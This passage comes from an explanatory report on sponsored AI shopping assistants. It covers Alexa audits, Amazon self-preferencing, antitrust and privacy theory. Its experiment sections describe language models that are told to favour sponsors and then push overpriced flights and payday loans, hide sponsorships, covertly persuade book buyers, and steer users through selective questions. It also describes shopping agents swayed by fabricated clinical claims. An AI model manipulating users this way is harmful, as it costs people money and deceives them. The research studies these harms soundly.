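To find out how good these defaults were, the researchers played 1,000 requests beginning "buy me" to an Echo in India and simultaneously ran the same searches on Amazon's desktop site, using the same account and delivery address. Alexa usually gave a reason for its selection, describing the product as "Amazon's Choice" 662 times and as "a top result" 251 times.

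Alexa selected the first unsponsored desktop result for only 32% of the requests. Of the products it called "a top result", 19% were first on the desktop site, and 66 of the 251 were not on the first page. Every "Amazon's Choice" product had an average rating of at least four stars. Amazon also describes these products as well priced, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page.

The researchers then asked 100 people, mostly young men, to choose between Alexa's product and the first desktop result. They used 30 requests for which the two differed, and each person judged ten of them. People preferred the desktop result 73% of the time. If that rate held for every request for which the two differed, Alexa picked the less popular product in about half of all cases.

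The participants saw prices and ratings but not delivery times, which might have made some of Alexa's choices more appealing. Amazon also produces the desktop ranking, so the mismatch between that ranking and Alexa's choices does not show that either system served Amazon at the customer's expense. Dash and colleagues did not test whether Alexa favoured Amazon's own brands. Their study is still good evidence that shoppers who accept the spoken default often get something they would have passed over on a screen.

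### Shopping with Alexa in 2026

On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with Alexa+ to form Alexa for Shopping, which works in Amazon's app, on its website and on Echo speakers with screens. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by Workflow Labs, which found that Amazon's shopping assistant reduced a page of about 50 products to about five named recommendations. A typed conversation therefore also narrows the choice, though less than a speaker does.

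In June Amazon announced Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which let customers ask questions and complete a purchase without leaving the advertisement. According to Digiday, a language model generates the answers, so advertisers do not have to script them. The pizza chain Papa Johns and The Orchard, a Sony subsidiary using the format to sell concert tickets, signed up to test it. Amazon would not disclose the price. If a maker of cough drops bought such an advertisement, the same software would tell a customer whether the drops suited her throat and try to sell them to her.

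On 6 November Amazon began inviting some US customers to shop by text message. A customer can ask for dog food, a birthday present and paper towels in one message and get suggestions for each. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that Amazon did not say whether the replies would include advertising. Customers who register for a later invitation also sign up for Amazon's marketing texts.

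Amazon has published few figures on how these products change what people buy. Moz Thomas, the Amazon Prime director, told Modern Retail that customers complete three times as many purchases on Alexa+ as they did on the old Alexa, and talk to it twice as much. If both figures cover the same people, purchases per conversation have risen by only about half. Thomas gave no starting figure and did not say how Amazon made the comparison. Keen shoppers may also have been quicker to adopt Alexa+.

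Amazon also says Fire TV customers choose the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more often than they did with the old Alexa. As Rijo points out, Amazon did not give the original rate. A 40% increase could be from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. Many of these recommendations are for films, which a viewer can easily abandon after ten minutes.

Both figures could rise because the recommendations got better, or because customers found it harder to look at other products. An order that included the unwanted zinc supplement from the earlier example would still count as a completed purchase. To judge whether customers were better off, Amazon would need to compare the prices they paid with those of equivalent products, or ask them later whether they would make the same choice again.

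### How a small weight on profit changes the answer

Suppose an assistant scores each possible reply to the coughing woman using this formula:

score = (1 − λ) × fit + λ × margin

Fit measures how well a reply suits her, including its price, and margin measures how much the company earns from it. Both run from 0 to 1. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much margin counts, from λ = 0, where only fit matters, to λ = 1, where only margin does.

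The assistant has three candidates, with invented values. The company's own-brand lozenges have a fit of 0.70 and a margin of 0.90. A rival's lozenges have a fit of 0.90 and a margin of 0.30. Advice to gargle with warm salt water, which requires no purchase, has a fit of 0.95 and a margin of 0.

| Reply | Score at any λ | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.20 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free advice | 0.95 − 0.95λ | **0.855** | 0.760 | 0.665 |
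| Rival's lozenges | 0.90 − 0.60λ | 0.840 | **0.780** | 0.720 |
| Own-brand lozenges | 0.70 + 0.20λ | 0.720 | 0.740 | **0.760** |

The free advice ranks first until λ reaches about 0.14, where 0.95 − 0.95λ equals 0.90 − 0.60λ. The rival's lozenges rank first from there to 0.25, and the company's own brand does above that. A company could therefore give the customer's interests almost three-quarters of the weight and still recommend the product that suits her least.

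Paid placement enters the same formula through the margin. At λ = 0.30, the rival could win back the recommendation by paying enough to raise the company's margin on the rival's lozenges from 0.30 to just over 0.43. The company's own brand effectively sets a minimum bid, because the rival has to make up for the profit the company would lose by not recommending its own lozenges.

The woman cannot work out the weight λ from what she hears. If the assistant recommends the own-brand product, λ could be 0.3 or 0.9, or even zero if the system overestimated how well the product suited her. She doesn't know the fits, the margins or which replies the system rejected. Asking again would not help, because every λ above 0.25 produces the same answer. A reason such as "a top result" would not help her work out λ either.

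The system may not contain an explicit λ. A company could train its assistant on completed sales without telling it to favour profitable products. The free advice would never produce a sale, so the assistant would learn to stop offering it. It would then behave as though λ were well above zero.

### How Amazon ranks its own brands

Researchers who study Amazon's search results have a similar problem, because they can see the rankings but not Amazon's margins or its estimates of what customers want. Most compare Amazon's brands with products that have similar prices, ratings and delivery times. If Amazon's brands rank higher, the cause could be self-preferencing or some appeal to customers that the researchers did not measure.

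In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 real searches by 184 US shoppers who had agreed to install a browser extension. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. They also tended to be cheaper and have more reviews, and once the researchers accounted for such differences, the advantage fell to about four places. Across their checks, this was 30% to 60% of the advantage a product gained from being sponsored. The researchers could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and differences in those rates might justify some of the remaining gap.

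*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) used a different method and found almost no self-preferencing by Amazon in Germany, France and the UK. It drew on over a million daily observations of product visibility in Amazon's unsponsored search results. One test followed products for which Amazon and outside merchants took turns as the default seller. Amazon gained visibility from being the default seller in only one of eight samples, where the gain was 4.9%. In the other test, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close competitors.

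These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon always puts itself first. But Jürgensmeier and Skiera searched anonymously, so they could not test personalised results, and they excluded sponsored ones. They also adjusted for sales rank, which would hide some of any past favouritism, because favoured products would have sold more.

Sponsored positions matter because Amazon decides how to use them. In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues collected the recommendations on the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. The sponsored recommendations favoured Amazon's brands significantly more than those based on what other customers had viewed. According to *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), only 17 of the batteries were Amazon's own, and each of these appeared on average 520 times among the sponsored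 recommendations and 46 times among the others.

In 2019, Amazon told the US Congress, in answer to questions about its use of advertising space, that it decides how to use the space in its stores based on "what customers will find most helpful", and that it gives up advertising fees when it uses a slot for its own brands. The lost fees are a real cost, but Amazon pays no one else for the slot and does not have to outbid rivals for it at auction.

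The clearest sign that Amazon can adjust its own brands' prominence is that their search rankings fell after the European Union designated it a "gatekeeper", a platform subject to special rules, in September 2023. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) analysed 8.2 million listings from weekly searches for 100 common terms on 22 of Amazon's national sites. Amazon's brands initially ranked about 30 places higher than their prices, ratings and other recorded features would predict. About two months after the designation, this advantage suddenly fell to about 20 places, while the rankings of other major brands did not change.

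Amazon's batteries and socks are unlikely to have become much less appealing in a week, so a change in Amazon's system is the more likely explanation for the drop. Most of the drop came from changes in which Amazon products appeared in the results. The regulation may not have been the only cause, because the drop also occurred outside Europe and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the designation. In its March 2024 compliance report, Amazon said that its ranking was unbiased and did not depend on whether a product was its own.

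### The case for house brands and sponsored results

A house brand can be a good deal. In the 2023 study by Farronato and colleagues, Amazon's brands were about 30% cheaper than similar products. If shoppers like cheap house-brand lozenges, ranking those lozenges near the top saves shoppers time.

The best evidence for this defence comes from an experiment by the same three economists. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) asked 1,579 US shoppers to pick products from categories such as pain relievers, allergy medicines and batteries. One shopper in three would win one of the chosen products, so they had a reason to choose carefully. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from some participants, who picked products with similar prices and ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search for longer or visit other shops more.

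The economists then used a model to estimate *consumer surplus*, the value of a purchase to the customer minus what she pays. In the model, removing Amazon's brands from the results reduced consumer surplus by 5.4%, or about 17 cents per search. Moving the brands down to the positions their features seemed to justify also reduced it slightly, because some shoppers particularly liked those brands and benefited from finding them quickly.

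This is much stronger evidence about customers' welfare than a ranking gap. But it covers only short-run effects on frequent Amazon customers using computers, and would miss later harm, for example if rivals stopped developing new products. Fradkin, a co-author, joined Amazon in August 2025. According to the paper, the team had completed the research before then.

The result may not carry over to a smart speaker. Shoppers in the experiment who disliked Amazon's brand could look at the next product, so prominent placement helped those who wanted the brand and did little harm to the others. If Alexa names only Amazon's brand, people who would prefer another product have to ask for it. The participants were also choosing household goods at a computer, whereas someone using Alexa might be answering an unexpected question while ill.

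A seller whose product suits more people makes more sales from each sponsored result, so it can afford to bid more, and an auction may push good products to the top. Advertising also helps new products get noticed before they have reviews, and the fees help pay for the service. But bids also depend on the profit per sale, so an expensive, mediocre product can outbid a cheap, effective one.

In categories that included Amazon's brands, 28% of the products chosen by shoppers who saw the normal site had appeared in sponsored positions. This does not show that sponsorship helped the shoppers, who may have chosen those products because they were prominent. They may also not have noticed the sponsorship. In a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers, cited by Dash and colleagues (2021), half did not realise that they were seeing advertising on product pages. None of these studies measured whether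 sponsored results leave shoppers better or worse off overall.

### What competition law covers

In the leading European case on self-preferencing, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The court relied on the circumstances of the case, including how much the rivals depended on visitors from Google and how hard those visitors were to replace. It did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law when it favours its own service.

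To bring a similar case over cough drops, the Commission would have to show that Amazon was dominant in a relevant market and that its conduct could harm competition. Amazon could reply that manufacturers also sell through pharmacies and supermarkets. That argument would be weaker if many households started buying such products mainly by asking Alexa.

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and the Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm in each case. Jürgensmeier and Skiera note that a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

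The EU's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services that the European Commission can regulate, and its definition of ranking includes cases in which the customer receives only one result. The Commission's decisions of September 2023 covered Amazon's marketplace and advertising service but not Alexa. Even so, the act's ban on self-preferencing arguably already applies when Alexa picks cough drops from Amazon's store, because the product comes from the regulated marketplace whether the customer types or speaks. The argument is weaker if Alexa recommends something from outside the store, such as an Amazon medical service.

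Even if the ban covered Alexa completely, it would solve only part of the problem in the lozenge example. The company could no longer rank its own brand above the rival's for the extra profit, but the assistant could still rank the rival's lozenges above free advice, because the ban covers only how a gatekeeper ranks its products against similar ones from other sellers. Other companies could also still pay for placement.

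The United States has relied on a lawsuit, filed in September 2023, in which the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Among other things, they alleged that Amazon biased search results towards its own products over ones it knew to be better. The trial was due to begin in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*), and on 9 October 2026 the judge refused to delay it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*).

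Both sides have been trying to narrow the case. In October Amazon asked the judge to drop claims about its delivery business for merchants and about a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). On 4 December the judge heard economists for each side disagree about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial* (Koenig, 2026) describes the case as concerning an artificial price floor in online retail. The FTC could therefore win on prices without the judge setting a rule for how Amazon ranks products, let alone for what Alexa recommends aloud.

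The FTC and 22 states have also sued Amazon over the price of paid placement. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices on its site, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If they are right, advertisers were the direct victims, though some may have passed the cost on to shoppers. A win for the FTC could make the auctions more honest, but Amazon could still offer the woman whichever cough drops earned it the most.

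## Experiments on AI shopping assistants that have a sponsor

A company that runs a generative assistant can favour a seller without changing a ranking formula, by adding a sentence to the *system prompt*, the instructions that a language model receives before the user's words and that users normally don't see. Researchers can write system prompts too, so they can test this part of a sponsored conversation without access to a company's servers. In 2026 several groups did so, using flights, books and loans rather than health products such as cough drops.

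### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models the role of a travel assistant on a booking website. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them, but did not require it to. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule costing $500 to $699. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

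Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The prompts described the assistant's job as advising or helping customers as well as serving the sponsor, but didn't specify what to do when the two aims conflicted. Models given the same instructions handled this conflict very differently, so the instructions alone don't explain their behavior.

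Wu and colleagues also estimated what the models were responding to. As with the weight λ in the lozenge example, a single answer would not reveal this, so they varied the user's wealth and the company's commission over many requests. They used this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*₁)

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the prices of the unsponsored and sponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the company's commission rate. σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means the model favours the sponsor regardless of the sums involved. β measures how much the model responds to the burden on the user, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission.

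Most models favoured the sponsor because the prompt asked them to. Their recommendations also varied somewhat with the user's wealth, but few models responded consistently to the size of the commission. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users of apparently higher status. The rate was 64% for people with jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and 49% for people such as warehouse workers and single parents. The first group said they were travelling for concerts or holidays and the second for family or work emergencies, so the gap may partly reflect urgency rather than income.

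### Interruptions and omissions

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user's status and whether the model reasoned before answering. Grok 4.1 Fast also described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of these replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

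Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but the models did leave out information. On average, 21% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight concealed its price, mostly because of older or weaker models, and 65% did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. The prompts did not ask for disclosure, so these omissions are not evidence that a model was trying to deceive anyone, though they would still leave the customer without the information.

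A third experiment tested whether models would advertise a service that was unnecessary or likely to do harm. When users asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a sponsored study service in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never advertised it.

The harmful services were payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The users had urgent money problems, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote two lenders when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, while the other nine models did so more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 avoided the unnecessary study service but often promoted the loans, and Claude 4.5 Opus did the reverse. Testing an assistant on only one kind of product would therefore not show that it is safe for advertising.

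### A replication, and a prompt that helps

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. Two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had been in the original study. The other ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%, so the main result held on mostly different models.

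The exact rates are less certain, because both teams used another language model as a judge to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed even more about whether replies concealed a sponsorship, with rates from 5% to 34%. In an early attempt, one judge used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned blank verdicts, which wrongly lowered the measured rate of sponsored recommendations to 4.7%.

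The replication also confirmed that commission had little effect. Raising it from 1% to 20% barely changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points.

Maier and colleagues then tested ways users could protect themselves. They added one of four instructions, each no longer than about two dozen words, to the user's request. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

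| Instruction added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

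The last instruction, the user's request for a table, nearly eliminated the effect and worked better than changing the system prompt. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interests reduced its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table reduced it to zero. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer.

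The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the instruction that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The unsponsored flight was always cheaper, so a model that followed this rule would avoid the sponsored one with or without a table. The rule would not help if the sponsored product were cheap but poor. The instruction to disregard sponsorship doesn't mention price, so it is better evidence that users can counter the bias itself.

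Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that someone in financial distress is unable to compare offers, so only safety training by the model's developer would solve the problem, not better-informed users or price-comparison services. This is plausible, but they tested the four instructions only on flights. They did not test, for example, whether asking for a table of options would stop the models from promoting payday loans.

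The count of harmful promotions also relied on keywords, so it included any reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2%. That is a small sample for such a precise estimate, but the rates are high enough that a somewhat larger error would not change the conclusion.

Someone buying cough drops through a smart speaker would struggle to use this advice. She would have to suspect a sponsor, know what to say and follow a table read aloud. In the patent's conversation, she also hasn't asked for a recommendation, so she has no request to add an instruction to.

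### What persuasion does to buyers

These experiments measured what models recommend, but not whether people follow the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow them. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told participants they would receive the book afterwards.

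The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books shown to participants to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed them several books at a time. In the last column of the table, each participant's score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

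| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

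Chatting alone made little difference, since the first two rates do not differ significantly. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the model was instructed to persuade them. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias, and more than half of those told that it would promote some products still chose a sponsored book. The labels and warning may have had a small effect, but the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant.

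The models rarely invented facts about the books. They wrote more about sponsored books and connected them to the reader's tastes, while describing other books flatly or adding caveats. These flat descriptions and caveats were the strongest predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book. That is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation. But it suggests that labelling the sponsored product may leave much of the problem unsolved, since a reader can see the label and still not realise that the assistant is underselling everything else.

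Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

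Salvi and colleagues take the first of these results as a sign that people were genuinely convinced, since people talked into a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the money. The result is reasonable evidence that the persuasion did not leave many people with books they disliked. It does not establish that the groups valued their books equally, because the choice showed only whether someone valued a book at more or less than a dollar. Most people in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

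The design also limited the harm the persuasion could do. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were typically as good as the others. A real sponsor may be paying for the recommendation because its product is expensive, in which case the same amount of persuasion could cost the customer more.

### Asking the question that suits the sponsor

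An assistant can favour a seller before it recommends anything by choosing questions whose answers will point towards that seller's product (*selective elicitation*). *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. The sponsored pair is much more comfortable, and the rival is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the third feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and a system that relies only on that answer will recommend the sponsored pair.

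Li tested this with one language model that asked the question and a separate system that chose the product without knowing who the sponsor was. In 40 test cases, the second system chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The figure was still 40% when the prompt told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale. It rose to 70% when the prompt told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's.

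Each synthetic user was a set of invented preferences, which a simple program used to answer questions honestly. The biased question led to a worse product than the neutral one in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none. The mild commercial instruction had no effect. "Worse" means a lower score on a formula that Li wrote, and all the product categories followed the same template. The experiment demonstrates how selective elicitation could work, but it is not evidence that any company uses it or that it would leave real shoppers worse off.

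The result matters most for auditing. Li had another model check 20 of the biased conversations, and it rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, even though in five of them the user had ended up with a clearly inferior product. An auditor who also checked which features the assistant had asked about would have caught these cases.

The same method would suit the advertiser-funded follow-up questions in Amazon's auction patent. Suppose a sponsor's lozenges numb the throat better than a rival's but cost twice as much, and both come in cherry. An assistant could ask whether the woman cares more about numbing or flavour. If she says numbing, the sponsor's lozenges seem like the better choice, even if she would have chosen the cheaper ones if asked about price.

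### When the shop has the sponsor

The assistant in these experiments works for a company with something to sell. A shopper could instead use a *shopping agent* that has no sponsor. This software searches a shop and buys on her behalf, but the shop may still influence it through product labels, positions and descriptions.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where researchers can randomly vary what an agent sees and measure how its choices change. The models shopped differently. Li summarises the work as showing that agents' responses to sponsored labels and platform endorsements differ, so a shopper's choice of agent could affect which product she gets from the same page.

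*CAVEAT* (2026) found that a sponsored position could strongly influence a capable agent. In a simulated shop, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product every time without sponsored placement, but only 63.3% of the time with it. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot increased its sales from none in 60 attempts to 48 in 60, even though the slot was labeled and a human shopper might learn to skip it.

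*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring such effects in money. Researchers add a marketing cue to one of two products, then raise that product's price until an agent chooses it only half the time. If an agent still chose a packet of cough drops marked "doctor recommended" half the time when it cost $1 more than an otherwise equal packet, the cue would be worth $1 to the seller.

Health claims may be especially effective at swaying AI shopping assistants. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to choose between skincare products with identical ratings, prices and ingredients. The models always chose the well-known brand over nine invented ones. But when an invented brand's description included evidence-style claims, such as a fabricated clinical trial, the models chose it 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without them. These claims had about the same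 effect as a 15% price cut. With warnings of limited stock, the rate was only 12%.

No sponsor paid the assistant in that experiment. Banning paid placement would therefore not stop a maker of throat lozenges from using invented medical evidence to influence an assistant that does not check the claims.

### The untested parts of the cough case

Several parts of the cough-drop conversation closely resemble what happened in these experiments. Models recommended the more expensive of two similar products, interrupted one request with a sponsored alternative, did not disclose the sponsorship, and advertised a service alongside free help. People often followed persuasive recommendations without noticing the bias. These results are good evidence that a company could get such behaviour from a language model with a short instruction, but not that Amazon has given Alexa such an instruction.

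None of these studies used a voice assistant. The book buyers could read several descriptions and go back to them, whereas a speaker may name only one product. Since the models' most effective tactics seemed to involve underselling the alternatives, a speaker might get the same result by not mentioning them. But a long sales pitch that people will skim on a screen could quickly become irritating when read aloud.

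None of the studies included users who were ill, or gave a model a status tag such as "sore throat". The closest was one of the five payday-loan situations, in which a user could not afford insulin for a younger brother, but Wu and colleagues did not report its results separately. In their flight experiment, how often models favoured the sponsor varied with the user's job and circumstances, although the prompt did not tell them to use that information. A model might also respond to a tag for illness, either by protecting the user or by pushing the sponsor's product harder.

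Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same request with and without a "sore throat" tag, and with and without a sponsor. If the tag led to more expensive recommendations only when there was a sponsor, the sponsorship would be the likely cause.

The effects of repeated use at home are harder to predict. Each book buyer took part in one session, while a household may talk to the same assistant for years. Salvi and colleagues suggest that familiarity could increase trust and make persuasion more effective, or make people more sceptical. An assistant could also learn which questions and arguments work on a particular person, which was not possible for any of the models in these experiments.

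## Where serving an unstated need becomes selling an inference

Not every unrequested offer is wrong, even though a sponsor can change what an assistant recommends. The coughing woman in Amazon's patent gladly accepted the cough drops and could expect them within the hour, so anyone who objects to the offer has to explain what was wrong with it.

### The case for making the offer

If a friend in the kitchen had heard the woman cough and offered to pick something up from the pharmacy, nobody would call it an invasion of privacy. Alexa's offer has much the same merits. It addresses a problem she has, takes a few seconds and ends if she says no. Cough drops are also cheap and almost harmless. A rule that assistants may respond only to stated needs would also forbid useful remarks, such as a reminder that the oven is still on.

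Advertising has a similar defence. As Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain in *Online Manipulation* (2019), its supporters argue that it tells consumers what they can buy, so that they choose better and supply adjusts to demand. Targeting should also mean fewer irrelevant interruptions, and the revenue can fund free services.

Data appears to make advertising more effective. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that after European privacy rules restricted the use of data, banner advertisements became about 65% less effective at raising people's stated intention to buy. This hurt advertisers, but buyers were worse off only if the advertisements had led them to things worth buying. Eduardo Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti found that products in targeted advertisements tended to cost more and come from lower-quality sellers than alternatives people could find by searching.

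In *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls it innocuous to advertise dog food to dog owners, but not to push payday loans at people identified as emotionally and financially vulnerable. Many defenders of advertising could accept that distinction. Advertising cough drops to people with coughs resembles the dog food case because they have an ordinary use for the product, but being ill might make them worse shoppers, which owning a dog doesn't.

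The comparison with a friend is also incomplete, because the friend earns nothing from the cough drops and will probably have forgotten the cough by the weekend. If the friend were taking a commission from a lozenge maker, the woman would want to know, and might start to wonder about earlier favours.

### Which flows of information fit a home

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) introduced lawyers to her theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy. The norms of each social setting determine what is appropriate.

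Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, writes that a full description of an information flow must specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. She calls these terms the *transmission principle*, which might be "in confidence", "with consent" or "for sale". When a patient tells her doctor about a cough, she sends information about her own health in confidence. If the doctor then sells it to an advertiser, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the sale breaks the norms of medicine.

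Software inferred that the woman in the kitchen was ill, though she had told nobody. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to steps up a food chain, in which "higher-order" data feeds on "lower-order" data. One of her examples is the American retailer Target, whose analysts used purchase records to identify pregnant customers.

Nissenbaum rejects the common corporate reasoning that a company holding purchase records legitimately may use whatever it can infer from them. A customer may accept that Target knows what she bought and still be shocked that it knows she is pregnant. There may even be a case for restricting the use of data about toiletries and vitamins because of what it reveals. By the same argument, permission to process a spoken request for food does not include permission to use an inference from it that the speaker has a sore throat.

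The theory works less well if Amazon detects the cough and then sells the woman its own cough drops. No advertiser receives the information. Only its use has changed, and use is not one of the theory's five parameters. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

Contextual integrity allows some new flows of information. Nissenbaum would compare each one with existing practice by weighing the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger others as well as themselves. Similarly, a father at home might stop asking a smart speaker about his child's fever because he expects a sales pitch.

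The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks the theory would backfire in court. He explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that a judge who faces a new technology must first find an older setting that resembles it. In a case about the cough drops, Amazon's lawyers could point to a pharmacy counter, where staff suggest remedies to people who cough, while the woman's lawyers could point to a conversation with a relative at home. Diamantis expects companies to win such arguments over time because they have more money and go to court more often.

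This is a serious objection to contextual integrity as a legal rule, although Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better. The objection matters less if the theory is used as a checklist. A notice that voice data helps to "personalise" a service omits most of the theory's five parameters, so a user cannot tell whether a lozenge maker will learn that she has a sore throat.

### What people say they accept

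Surveys can replace some of the argument about norms with measurement. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin ran two large studies in which people judged short scenarios. According to Nissenbaum, people cared about all five parameters, and the results supported her claim that people interpret an incomplete description in different ways.

In 2018 Noah Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable they found flows of smart-home data. The survey covered 3,840 flows, which differed in the device, information, recipient and conditions. On average, people accepted flows the owner had consented to and objected to flows for advertising or indefinite storage. In a 2017 study by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 1,007 people rated scenarios involving connected devices. They were less comfortable with data collection in private places than in public ones, and more willing to allow uses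 they saw as beneficial.

Nathan Malkin and colleagues (2019) questioned 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about recordings from their own devices. The owners did not consider most of these recordings very sensitive, but they strongly opposed their use by other companies or for advertising.

People tend to accept uses that benefit them and reject commercial ones. An offer of cough drops is both, and none of these studies tested that combination. People may also mind less than they say, since Malkin's participants had all bought speakers or at least kept them. But the results are evidence against the idea that people who talk to a speaker at home have agreed to advertising based on what it hears.

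### When influence is hidden

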